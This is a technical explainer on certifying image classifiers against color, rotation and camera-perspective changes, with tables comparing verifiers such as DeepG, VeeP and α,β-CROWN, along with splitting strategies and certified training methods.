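In the same 200-image experiments that produced the color ranges given earlier, Mohapatra and colleagues compared the feature layer with boxes. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Their verifier for the fully connected networks was CROWN, and they searched for the largest change it could certify by repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer had to lie. One baseline used the same ε for every pixel, and the other gave each pixel its own. These are the average results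 for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units:

| Method | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, same ε for all pixels | 0.00316 | 0.00167 | 0.00043 |
| Box, own ε for each pixel | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Feature layer | 0.347 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| Feature layer and splitting | 0.974 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Nearest adversarial example found | 1.456 | 0.342 | 0.263 |

A hue shift of 0.00316 changes no color value by more than 0.00316, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The simplest box therefore certifies almost nothing. With the feature layer alone, the certified hue shift is about 110 times as large, or 21 degrees of the color wheel, which is enough to turn the muted red pixel into (0.8, 0.41, 0.2), a reddish orange.

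The paper states that the feature layer with splitting improves on the better box 51-fold for hue. But 0.974 is about 35 times 0.028, which is still a large improvement. The factor of 51 seems to come from the attack value of 1.456.

The gap between the largest change certified with the layer alone and the change at which an attack succeeds depends on the network and the feature. On the traffic-sign network, the verifier certified saturation changes of up to 0.38, and an attack succeeded at 0.444. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it certified lightness changes only up to 18% of the attack value. Splitting the range of δ into smaller ranges and certifying each separately raised this to 93%. For hue, a third of the distance to the nearest known adversarial example remained undecided.

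The comparison somewhat understates what boxes can do, because the paper reports splitting the range only for the feature layer, and splitting also shrinks the boxes. With the better box, about 35 pieces of width 0.028 might cover a hue range of 0.974, if the margin stayed as large across that range as it is near the original image. Under the same assumption, the feature layer would need about three pieces. So the feature layer's advantage is mainly that the verifier has to run far less often.

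### Keeping the layer in memory

A feature layer for a large photograph can be too big to store. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen had this problem with color features on ImageNet, where images are 224 by 224 pixels. The layer first computes 50,176 shifted values, one per pixel, such as the pixel's new hue. It then converts these into 150,528 color values. If every color value has a weight for every shifted value, the layer has about 7.6 billion weights, which take more than 60 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For a CIFAR-10 image, the weights would take only about 25 megabytes.

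Only about one in 50,000 of those weights is nonzero, because each pixel's color depends only on its own hue. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, VeeP, therefore uses sparse layers, which store only the nonzero weights and their positions. Sparse layers don't change the bounds, but they let VeeP pass color neighborhoods of ImageNet photographs to GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

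### Rotation: sample, fit, shift

Mohapatra and colleagues also write rotation as a feature layer, but with much less success than for color. A verifier that bounds the sine, the cosine and the interpolation separately adds error at each step. Cohen and colleagues say this is why feature layers produce loose bounds for geometric changes.

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid these accumulated errors with a system called DeepG. It treats the whole calculation as one function p(θ), which gives the value of one pixel at angle θ, and encloses the graph of this function between two straight lines. Cohen and colleagues describe how it finds the lower line:

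1. Sample a number of angles and compute the pixel's value at each. Find the line Aθ + B that lies on or below all the sampled values and has the smallest average distance from them. This is a small linear program.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the distance p(θ) − Aθ − B can change with the angle.
3. Use L to bound how far p(θ) can dip below the line between the samples, and shift the line down by that amount.

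Suppose an image rotates by up to 2 degrees, and one pixel's value falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at θ = 0.75° and then rises to 0.7, changing by 0.4 per degree throughout. The samples at 0°, 1° and 2° are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The flat line at 0.3 is one of the best-fitting lower bounds for these samples, but it is not a valid lower bound for the whole rotation, because the pixel drops to 0.2 between the first two samples.

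To find the necessary shift, DeepG starts at the middle of the range. At 1° the pixel lies exactly on the line, and no angle is more than 1° away, so the pixel can be at most 0.4 below the line. DeepG then halves the range, bounds each half the same way, and keeps halving whichever piece has the worst bound. In the example, two pieces reduce the possible dip from 0.4 to 0.2, and four pieces reduce it to 0.1. Shifting the line down by 0.1 gives 0.2, which is the pixel's true minimum. DeepG stops when the shift exceeds the necessary amount by no more than a chosen tolerance.

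The upper line works the same way in reverse. The verifier can then replace every pixel with one of its lines and continue substituting backwards until only θ is left. Because all the lines depend on the same θ, changes in different pixels can still cancel. An interval for each pixel is the special case in which both lines are flat. The verifier loses each pixel's exact position between its lines, so it has to allow any value there, whatever values the other pixels take.

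Balunovic and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal, meaning that the bounds approach the best straight lines as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks. But even the best straight lines leave a gap between the bounds and a curved function.

With several parameters, such as a rotation angle and a scaling factor, the lines become planes. DeepG applies one transformation to the entire image, so it cannot describe a scene in which two robot arms rotate in different directions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends the method to several objects that move separately, in systems where a network's output affects the next camera image.

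DeepG is slow because it solves separate linear programs for every pixel and refines each shift by repeated halving. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces the linear program with a direct calculation. They prove that the best line always touches at least one sampled point. For a line through a given point, the other samples limit the slope to an interval. The average distance is linear in the slope, so the best slope is at one end of that interval. The program calculates this slope for every sampled point and keeps the best line. It also replaces the repeated halving with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle many pixels at once. Cohen and colleagues report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision.

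### More than one line per side

The example pixel's curve is V-shaped, so any single straight line below it leaves a large gap on at least one side. The verifier can match the curve exactly by using the higher of two lines, 0.5 − 0.4θ and 0.4θ − 0.1, at each angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds every pixel this way, with the highest of several lines below the curve and the lowest of several lines above it.

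Finding the best set of lines together is difficult, so the method divides the range of angles in advance and fits one line to the samples in each part. Each line must also stay below the samples in every other part, because otherwise the highest of the lines could cross the curve. The method then shifts the whole bound using the same kind of Lipschitz search as DeepG.

These bounds always describe a convex region, so they can follow a V-shaped curve closely from below but not from above. Adding lines brings them closer to the convex hull of the pixel's curve, which is the tightest they can get. They help most when the curve has one sharp bend. With two lines per side, the advantage over single lines grew for rotations up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25, then fell as the curves developed more bends.

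Batten and colleagues tested both kinds of bounds on 50 MNIST images with VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They did not split the range, and they stopped each run after 30 minutes. These are the shares of images verified on a small convolutional network:

| Change | One line per side | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
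| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The average running time also fell in all four tests, for example from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds for rotation. The extra lines make the problem larger, but the tighter bounds let the solver finish sooner.

On a fully connected network with two layers, the same verifier settled every case of shearing. With one line per side, it verified 20% of the images and reported counterexamples for 80%, compared with 26% and 74% with two lines. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images with a counterexample in the one-line run were robust, so their counterexamples were spurious, like (0.6, 0.7) in the two-pixel box, although the paper calls the reported counterexamples valid. VENUS is complete only for the set it is given, which here was larger than the feature neighborhood.

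Extra lines add almost nothing when the range is short, because the pixel curves are then nearly straight. Batten and colleagues tested a combination of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, divided into four parts. They certified 66% of the images with two lines per side and 65% with one. DeepG had certified 54.2%, so most of the improvement came from a better verifier.

Batten and colleagues prefer to verify the whole range at once instead of splitting it into parts, because each additional part requires another run of the verifier. Cohen and colleagues prefer to split it, which they consider a very effective way to gain precision, and they object that mixed-integer solvers have trouble with large networks. Both positions make sense for the networks each group has in mind. Tighter pixel bounds are worth the effort if a complete verifier can handle the network. If only fast, incomplete verifiers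 can handle it, it is probably better to compute simple bounds quickly and use many parts.

### When the camera moves

When a camera turns or moves, nearer parts of a surface change more in the picture than distant ones, an effect that rotation, scaling and shearing cannot reproduce. In May 2026, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extended the bounds of Batten and colleagues to such changes. A homography is the map between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. It produces perspective by dividing each new pixel position by a quantity that stands for depth.

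For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, let a be a pixel's horizontal distance from the image center and f the focal length, both in pixels. The pixel takes its new value from a point at distance

a₀ = f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

in the original image. With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the central pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels to the side. A pixel with a = 20 takes it from 29.3, a shift of 9.3 pixels. Interpolation then supplies the pixel value, and the rest of the method works as before: sample, fit and shift.

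Because of the division, the function jumps at any angle where the denominator reaches zero, and no Lipschitz constant exists there. For a = 20 this happens at 78.7 degrees. In the paper's experiments the critical angles were all between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges that it verifies. Within those ranges, the position in the original image changes fastest either at one end of the range or at a single angle given by a simple formula, so the program can compute a valid limit on the rate of change directly. It also checks some angles that the earlier program left out. Omitting them could make L too small, and then the shift might also be too small, which would make the bound unsound.

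The older program cannot handle perspective, so the paper compares the two on ordinary rotations:

| Images and rotation | Area between bounds, Batten and colleagues | Area, new method | Seconds per image, Batten and colleagues | Seconds, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 0.00948 | 0.00942 | 87.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 0.01094 | 0.01083 | 910.3 | 98.7 |
| MNIST, 20° | 0.0933 | 0.0881 | 90.3 | 36.2 |
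| CIFAR-10, 20° | 0.151 | 0.140 | 891.0 | 530.9 |

For CIFAR-10 at 5 degrees, the new method took 89% less time, partly because it processes pixels in parallel and partly because it halves the range from the start, which reduced the average number of search steps from 124 to 35.5. The bounds improved by only about 1% at 5 degrees and by up to 7% at 20 degrees.

Computing the pixel bounds can still take longer than verifying the network. In the paper's camera experiments on CIFAR-10, it took about 45 times as long. For the traffic-sign networks, verification took 18 times as long as computing the bounds, and many runs reached their time limit.

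The formula is exact for any scene if the camera only turns, but if the camera changes position, the surface must be flat with nothing in front of it, since a nearby object would shift against the background and reveal or hide parts of it. Large movements are harder even for a flat surface, because the pixel curves bend more often. In the rotation tests, quadrupling the range increased the area between the bounds by a factor of 9 on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10.

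## What can be done when the answer is "unknown"?

When a verifier returns "unknown", the user can search for a real image that the network misclassifies, compute a tighter bound, or split the neighborhood into smaller parts and verify each separately. The user can also retrain the network, but any certificate would then apply only to the retrained network.

It makes sense to search for a counterexample first, because the search is quick. With a single feature, trying 1,000 values of δ means running the network 1,000 times, and one misclassified image proves that the network is not robust over the neighborhood. The failed proof can also be used to choose which values to try. A verifier with linear bounds produces a straight line that lies below the margin, and the network is most likely to fail where that line is lowest. In the one-pixel example, the slope a = 0 gives the line 0.25 − x′,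 which is lowest at x′ = 1, where it equals −0.75. But the network's true margin is 0.25 at every brightness, so this counterexample is spurious and the answer remains "unknown".

### Cheap verifiers first

Tighter bounds take more computation, and many images don't need them. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) therefore run several verifiers, starting with the one that takes the least computation, and stop as soon as one proves robustness. One proof is enough if every verifier in the cascade is sound. The cascade certifies every image that at least one of its verifiers can certify.

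They tested a linear relaxation followed by a semidefinite one on two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, using ε-balls with ε = 0.1. The linear method certified 42% of the images on one network and 82% on the other, which had been trained with a similar relaxation. The semidefinite method certified 88% on both but took 329 minutes per image. The cascade also certified 88%, and took 191 minutes per image on the first network and 59 on the second. These time savings of 42% and 82% match the shares of images that the linear method certified, because those images skipped the semidefinite method and the linear method's running time was negligible. A cascade therefore saves little time on a network where the faster verifier certifies few images.

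In another of their tests, the cascade certified 36% of the images and the semidefinite method alone only 22%, because its solver failed to converge on some of them. Maleki and Adibi classify an image as "non-robust" if every verifier in the cascade fails, which leaves out the answer "unknown". Up to 48% of the images in this test could have been robust, and 36% were certified, so 12% were undecided.

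### Splitting the feature range

Splitting works because a verifier's bounds get tighter as the range gets shorter. Take a part of the one-pixel brightness range that has width w and is centered on 0.5. The sums for h₁ and h₂ now range only from −w to w, and with a = 0.5 the linear bound on the margin is

0.25 − w/2

For the whole range, w = 1 and the bound is −0.25, as before. The proof succeeds once w is below 0.5. Cutting the range in the middle is even better because it makes both units stable on each half, so the bound is exactly 0.25.

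Interval bounds give 0.25 − 2w on any part of this range with width w, so each part must be narrower than 0.125. A verifier can therefore prove this network robust with nine equal parts and interval bounds, or with two parts and linear bounds. Which is faster depends on how long each pass takes.

As the width w of a part shrinks to zero, the part shrinks to a single image and the bound approaches the network's actual margin. So if the margin stays above some positive number over the whole range, verification will always succeed once the parts are narrow enough, apart from rounding errors. The remaining problem is how many parts this takes.

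If each of k features needs r parts, the verifier has to check rᵏ combinations, a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, split small changes of rotation, contrast and brightness this way. Using 4 parts per feature gave 64 combinations for each image, and using 10 gave 1,000. For an ε-ball around a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting the input range is therefore practical for one or two features, but not for independent changes to every pixel.

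### Equal parts, and the rotation results

The simplest method is uniform splitting, which divides the range into equal parts and verifies them one by one. Its running time is proportional to the number of parts. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few parts were enough for color changes, but rotation would have needed about 40,000, which would have taken too much computation.

They reduced this number by also dividing each part into subparts and merging the ranges, as in the test on ten MNIST images described earlier. The verifier uses the same pair of lines per unit for all the subparts, so it has to construct the lines, which is the expensive step, only once per part. For the results below, each part covered 0.5 degrees and had 100 subparts. The numbers are average certified angles in degrees:

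| Network | One pass, no subparts | One pass, 10 subparts | Many 0.5° parts, 100 subparts each | Nearest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, same design, adversarial training | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
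| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |

On the first MNIST network, splitting into about 93 parts increased the certified angle 74-fold, to 90% of the smallest angle at which an attack succeeded. On the CIFAR-10 networks, splitting increased the certified angle more than a thousandfold, but only to 35 to 39% of the attack angle.

The parts may have been too wide for CIFAR-10. On the convolutional network, the angle certified in one pass grew roughly in proportion to the number of subparts, from 0.008 degrees with one to 0.042 with ten. At that rate, 100 subparts would reach about 0.4 degrees, which is less than the width of a part. Using narrower parts might therefore have certified more, but it would have taken longer to run.

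The width matters so much because uniform splitting tends to fail completely when the parts are too wide. In the test on ten MNIST images, using parts of 0.3 degrees without subparts certified 0.27 degrees in total. Dividing each part into five subparts raised the total to 50 degrees.

### Halving after each failure

Branch and bound starts with the whole range, and whenever the verifier fails on a part, it cuts that part in half and tries both halves, so it doesn't need a width in advance. In the one-pixel example it needs three calls, one that fails on the whole range and two that succeed on the halves.

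Branch and bound works well if only some of the range is difficult. Suppose the parts near the far end must be 1/64 of the range wide for the verifier to succeed, but parts elsewhere can be much wider. Uniform splitting then takes 64 calls, while branch and bound can finish in 13, six of which fail. If every part has to be that narrow, branch and bound makes 63 failed calls in addition to the 64 successful ones.

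The failed calls can also be slower than the successful ones. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured verifiers that refine their bounds in several steps, and found that on large networks or wide ranges the running time grows roughly exponentially with the width of the range. Branch and bound starts with the widest ranges, so it can spend much of its time on proof attempts that cannot succeed.

### Splitting on neurons

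A verifier can also leave the range as it is and split on an unstable ReLU. It considers the case where the unit's sum z is at least 0 and the output is z, and the case where z is at most 0 and the output is 0. The verifier doesn't have to use a triangle for that unit in either case. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in both cases, the network is robust.

In the one-pixel example, splitting on h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x′) is enough. If its sum is at most 0, then h₂ = 0, and the lower line with slope 1 for h₁ gives

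margin ≥ 1.25 + (2x′ − 1) − 0 − 2x′ = 0.25

If its sum is at least 0, then h₂ = 1 − 2x′, and the lower line with slope 0 for h₁ gives

margin ≥ 1.25 + 0 − (1 − 2x′) − 2x′ = 0.25

Splitting on h₁ instead works less well. In the case where its sum 2x′ − 1 is at least 0, the bound is x′ − 0.75 if the verifier keeps the old upper line 1 − x′ for h₂. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the bound is lowest at −0.75, when x′ = 0, but that point is outside this case because 2x′ − 1 is negative there.

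β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, makes use of this. Maleki and Adibi describe it as adding a constraint for each neuron it splits. The constraint enters the bound through a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upward:

margin ≥ x′ − 0.75 − β(2x′ − 1)

The term in brackets is never negative within the case, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, x′ cancels and the bound rises from −0.75 to −0.25. This is still negative, so the verifier has to split on h₂ as well. With suitable multipliers, all four resulting cases have a bound of 0.25. A better choice of neuron solves this example with two cases instead of four.

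α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes (α) and the best multipliers (β) together. The bounds on their own are incomplete, but splitting makes the verifier complete, because a network has only a finite number of ReLUs. Once a case fixes all of them, the network is linear within it, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum over a neighborhood with flat sides. With n unstable units, the verifier therefore needs at most 2ⁿ cases before it has either proved every one of them or found a real input that the network misclassifies. It usually proves many cases long before all their units are fixed, but with thousands of unstable units it can still run out of time.

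For a neighborhood with one or two features, splitting the input range usually works better than splitting on neurons. A single cut in δ narrows the ranges of all units at once, whereas splitting on a neuron fixes only that neuron's state. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen note that repeatedly cutting the widest input range has worked well when there are few inputs. For an ε-ball with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of one pixel changes very little, so splitting on neurons makes more sense.

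When a verifier encloses each rotated pixel between two straight lines, it includes images that no rotation produces. Dividing the range of angles can remove these images, unlike splitting on neurons, because it brings the lines closer together.

### How VeeP chooses the next part

VeeP, the tool by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, starts at the original image and extends the certified range one part at a time. Before each step, it predicts how wide the next part should be, because the proof fails and its time is wasted if the part is too wide, and the tool needs many more steps if the parts are too narrow.

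The prediction uses two functions of the width δ. The sensitivity S(δ) is the verifier's lower bound on the margin over a part of that width, so the proof succeeds if S(δ) is positive. The velocity V(δ) is the certified width divided by the time the verifier took, or 0 if the proof failed. VeeP approximates them with these curves:

S(δ) = α_S + β_S · exp(γ_S · δ)

V(δ) = α_V · δ · exp(−β_V · δ)

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen chose the curves because they fit measurements on several networks and three verifiers. The formula for V follows from dividing width by running time, if the time grows like exp(β_V · δ). Their rough explanation for S is that more units become unstable as a part gets wider, and each one makes the bound fall faster. This produces a chain of short straight pieces that get steeper and look like an exponential curve.

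VeeP then picks the width with the highest velocity among those with positive sensitivity. The velocity curve peaks at δ = 1/β_V, so VeeP uses that width if the sensitivity is positive there. Otherwise, it uses the largest width at which the sensitivity is positive.

Suppose S(δ) = 2 − 0.5 · exp(100δ). This curve starts at 1.5 and reaches zero at δ = 0.0139. With β_V = 50, the velocity peaks at 0.02, where the proof would fail, so VeeP chooses a width just below 0.0139. With β_V = 100, the velocity peaks at 0.01, so VeeP chooses 0.01. A wider part is predicted to succeed too, but it would take too long.

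To fit the curves, VeeP needs three points for S and two for V. Running the verifier just to get these points would waste time, so VeeP reuses the results of the last two steps. The third point for S is its value at δ = 0, which is the network's margin at the current image and takes one run of the network to compute. VeeP also shifts the older values of S by the difference between the current margin and the margin at the start of the older step.

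On one ImageNet photograph with a brightness target of 0.2, VeeP began with two fixed steps of 0.0001 and 0.001. It used these to predict a third step of 0.0028, which also succeeded and brought the certified brightness change to 0.0039. It continued this way until it reached 0.2.

Predictions can be wrong, so VeeP includes safeguards. If a part narrower than the predicted width failed recently, VeeP caps the prediction at the width that failed. It also subtracts a small constant from every prediction, but never goes below a minimum width of 10⁻⁵. A failed step wastes time but doesn't affect soundness, because VeeP adds a part to the certified range only after the verifier has proved it.

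When brightness and contrast vary together, VeeP covers the rectangle of settings with small squares. It first certifies a row of squares along the brightness axis, then adds rows with more contrast. Because the pieces are squares, it has to predict only one width per step. In the worst case, the number of successful steps grows exponentially with the number of features. With a target of 0.2 and a minimum width of 10⁻⁵, VeeP may need up to 20,000 successful steps for one feature and 400 million for two. The published tool supports at most two features.

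VeeP might be able to take wider steps if it bounded the differences between scores. Its published algorithm computes the sensitivity from separate bounds on the scores, and some parts that it now has to shrink might pass without shrinking.

### VeeP against the other two methods

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with uniform splitting and branch and bound on the feature range, using the same feature layers and verifier (GPUPoly) for all three. Each method had to certify the range up to the nearest adversarial example found by a grid search, which was almost everything that could be certified. They chose the width for uniform splitting by first testing several small ranges and taking the smallest width that the verifier could handle in any of them.

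Over 14 combinations of network and feature, with 50 images each, VeeP certified on average 96% of the target in 29 minutes. Branch and bound certified 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting 73% in 62. Some of the individual results are:

| Network and feature | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
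| CIFAR-10, saturation | 98% in 6 min | 100% in 21 min | 96% in 69 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| ImageNet, brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |

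The CIFAR-10 network has 311,000 neurons and the ImageNet network has 444,000. Most runs used one graphics processor for up to 90 minutes, but the brightness and contrast runs on CIFAR-10 had eight processors for three hours.

The averages combine two different situations. In seven of the 14 combinations, branch and bound also certified at least 98% of the target, so VeeP's only advantage was speed. In the other seven, VeeP certified 93% on average, compared with 50% for branch and bound. Prediction therefore helps most when the verifier can handle only a small fraction of the range at a time.

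VeeP's weakest result, 78% for hue on ImageNet, is hard to interpret because the published averages don't show why runs ended. The average running time was 41 minutes, so more than half of the runs must have ended before the time limit. Some of these probably reached the target, while others may have stopped because the verifier failed at the minimum width.

Verifying two larger networks, with 558,000 and 600,000 neurons, took up to three hours per image on eight processors. On ten images each, VeeP certified 92% of the brightness target on the larger network, while branch and bound certified 6%. For lightness, VeeP certified 93% and branch and bound certified 3%.

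When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen removed the time limit and tested two features on two networks, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method that knows the best width before every step. They didn't test a simpler adaptive rule, such as doubling the width after a success and halving it after a failure, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from fitting the curves.

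### Assuming a counterexample

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe VeeP as sound and as "precise" up to the minimum width of 10⁻⁵. If the verifier fails on a part this narrow, VeeP stops and assumes, without having to find a misclassified image, that the part contains an adversarial example. Their proof of precision depends on the same assumption, that the verifier makes no significant error on such a narrow part.

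The assumption can be false. If we change the constant 1.25 in the one-pixel network to 1.000004, the margin is 0.000004 at every brightness, so the network is robust. But on a part of width 0.00001 centered on 0.5, the linear bound is 0.000004 − 0.000005, which is negative. VeeP would stop there and wrongly assume that an adversarial example exists.

A margin this small is unusual, but a deep network can have much larger errors for the same width. If the error were 10,000 times as large, a margin of 0.04 would cause the same problem. A smaller minimum width makes false stops rarer but doesn't rule them out.

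The certified range is still valid, because it depends only on the proofs that succeeded. VeeP usually got close to a known adversarial example before it stopped, so the assumption can't have been badly wrong very often. But if a run stops early, the correct result is "robust up to this point, unknown beyond it". Testing the network on a few images from the unproven part could change "unknown" to "not robust", if it misclassifies one.

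### Reusing earlier proofs

Splitting produces many similar verification problems, so reusing earlier proofs may save work. One way is to store a template, a box of values at some hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved that the classification stays the same. For each new part, the verifier computes the part's ranges at that layer and checks whether they lie inside the template. If they do, the part is proved, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

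Das and colleagues derive a formula for the speedup in a network with L layers and templates after layer k:

speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ · (L − k)/L)

Here ρ is the share of parts that fit a template, and c is the extra time for building and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal running time. With seven layers, templates after the third layer, ρ = 80% and c = 0.05, verification is about 1.7 times as fast as without templates. If ρ falls to 5%, it is about 2% slower.

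A high match rate requires that different parts leave the same units unstable. A template has to include every unstable unit of every part it covers. If 100 parts each have ten unstable units, all different, the template has 1,000. The verifier's bounds for such a template would probably be too loose to prove anything.

How much templates help depends strongly on the network. In tests with changes to a few pixels, a fixed strategy from earlier work made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, no part matched a template. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 sample problems per image and skips them if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy, and at best 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates. For combined rotation,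 contrast and brightness changes, Das and colleagues found similar patterns in match rates on MNIST networks but didn't measure running times.

A verifier can also share work between images. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) criticize templates built from training images because building them takes hours and they work only with incomplete verifiers. Their own complete verifier, BaVerLy, verifies the ε-balls of several images of the same class together from a hidden layer onward. It combines them there because the network's values for such images tend to be closer together than at the input, where even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than a typical ε.

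If the joint proof succeeds, it certifies every image in the group. Otherwise, BaVerLy identifies one image that may not be robust, verifies it separately, and continues with the rest. Larger groups save more work when the proof succeeds, but they have more unstable units, and the running time can grow exponentially with the number of those units. BaVerLy adjusts the group size based on which sizes have succeeded so far. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one, and in the best case it reduced the total time from 24 hours to 6.

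## Can the classifier be changed so that a certificate is easier to obtain?

Splitting, tighter bounds and reused proofs all leave the network unchanged. If they fail, the user can change the classifier instead. Certified training chooses weights that make the network easy for a verifier to bound, though this usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Randomized smoothing wraps the network in a new classifier that runs it on many randomly changed copies of an image and returns the most common class.

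### Training on the verifier's bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the margin M falls. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)). A robust network must have a low loss everywhere in the neighborhood, so training would ideally reduce the highest loss there. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training therefore uses the loss at an image found by an attack, which may underestimate the highest loss. Certified training instead calculates the loss from the verifier's lower bound on the margin, which may overestimate it.

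The two methods produce very different networks. De Palma trained one network with each method for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which is two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and 73.3% under a standard set of strong attacks. A complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified 1.2% of the first 500 images. The other network, trained on a mixture of attacks and bounds, classified 81.6% correctly, and 70.7% under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network had no certified images, although it classified 41.6% correctly under attack.

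Most certified training uses interval bounds, and the one-pixel network from earlier shows how they affect the weights. Its true margin is 0.25 everywhere, which gives a loss of 0.58, but the interval bound of −1.75 gives a loss of 1.91. If we multiply the outputs of all three hidden units by a factor s, the true margin becomes 1.25 − s and the interval bound becomes 1.25 − 3s. Lowering s raises the bound three times as fast as the margin, so training on the bound reduces s quickly. At s = 0.4 the bound is 0.05, which proves the network robust without any splitting.

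In a real network, this pressure reduces accuracy. For a first-layer unit with 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the interval extends 2.4 to either side of its center at ε = 2/255 and 9.6 at ε = 8/255. Training on interval bounds therefore favors small weights. It also penalizes pairs of weights whose effects cancel, because interval bounds don't account for the cancellation. The network may need some of these large or canceling weights to tell cats from dogs.

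Training on the full neighborhood from the start tends to be unstable, so the usual schedule begins with ε = 0 and raises it over many passes through the data. The loss is a mixture,

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss from the bound)

and κ falls from 1 toward 0 as ε grows.

### Why loose bounds train well

In practice, training on the loosest bounds has worked best, even though tighter bounds overstate the worst case by less. De Palma attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth and continuous.

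Tighter bounds can jump when the weights change only slightly, which makes them harder to train with. One example is a common rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU in CROWN. If the unit's sum z ranges from l to u, the rule sets the line's slope to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. For a range of −1 to 0.99 the slope is 0, so the unit's lower bound at z = −1 is 0. If a small change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and that bound drops to −1. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the loss, and the gradient does not reflect such a jump. The interval bound avoids this problem because it changes gradually with the weights.

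This is a difficulty with optimization. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. Other researchers are looking for ways to train these networks.

### Current results and their cost in accuracy

The best recent methods train with both attacks and interval bounds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at an attacked image and the loss from the interval bound. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole neighborhood. Its training loss can therefore be lower than the true worst-case loss, but any certificate is still valid because a verifier checks the finished network over the full neighborhood.

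Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared these methods with two older ones, pure interval training and CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the last step. They tried 300 settings per method for each neighborhood size. No setting was best at everything, since higher accuracy usually meant fewer certificates. The table gives one good setting for each method on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the test images:

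| Method | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.8% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 33.8% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

At the smaller ε, the newer methods are clearly better on both measures. At the larger ε, all four methods certify about the same share, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled there. The older methods had looked worse partly because they were poorly tuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP's accuracy at ε = 2/255 rose almost 6 percentage points above its best published result.

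These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images instead, every method did worse at ε = 2/255.

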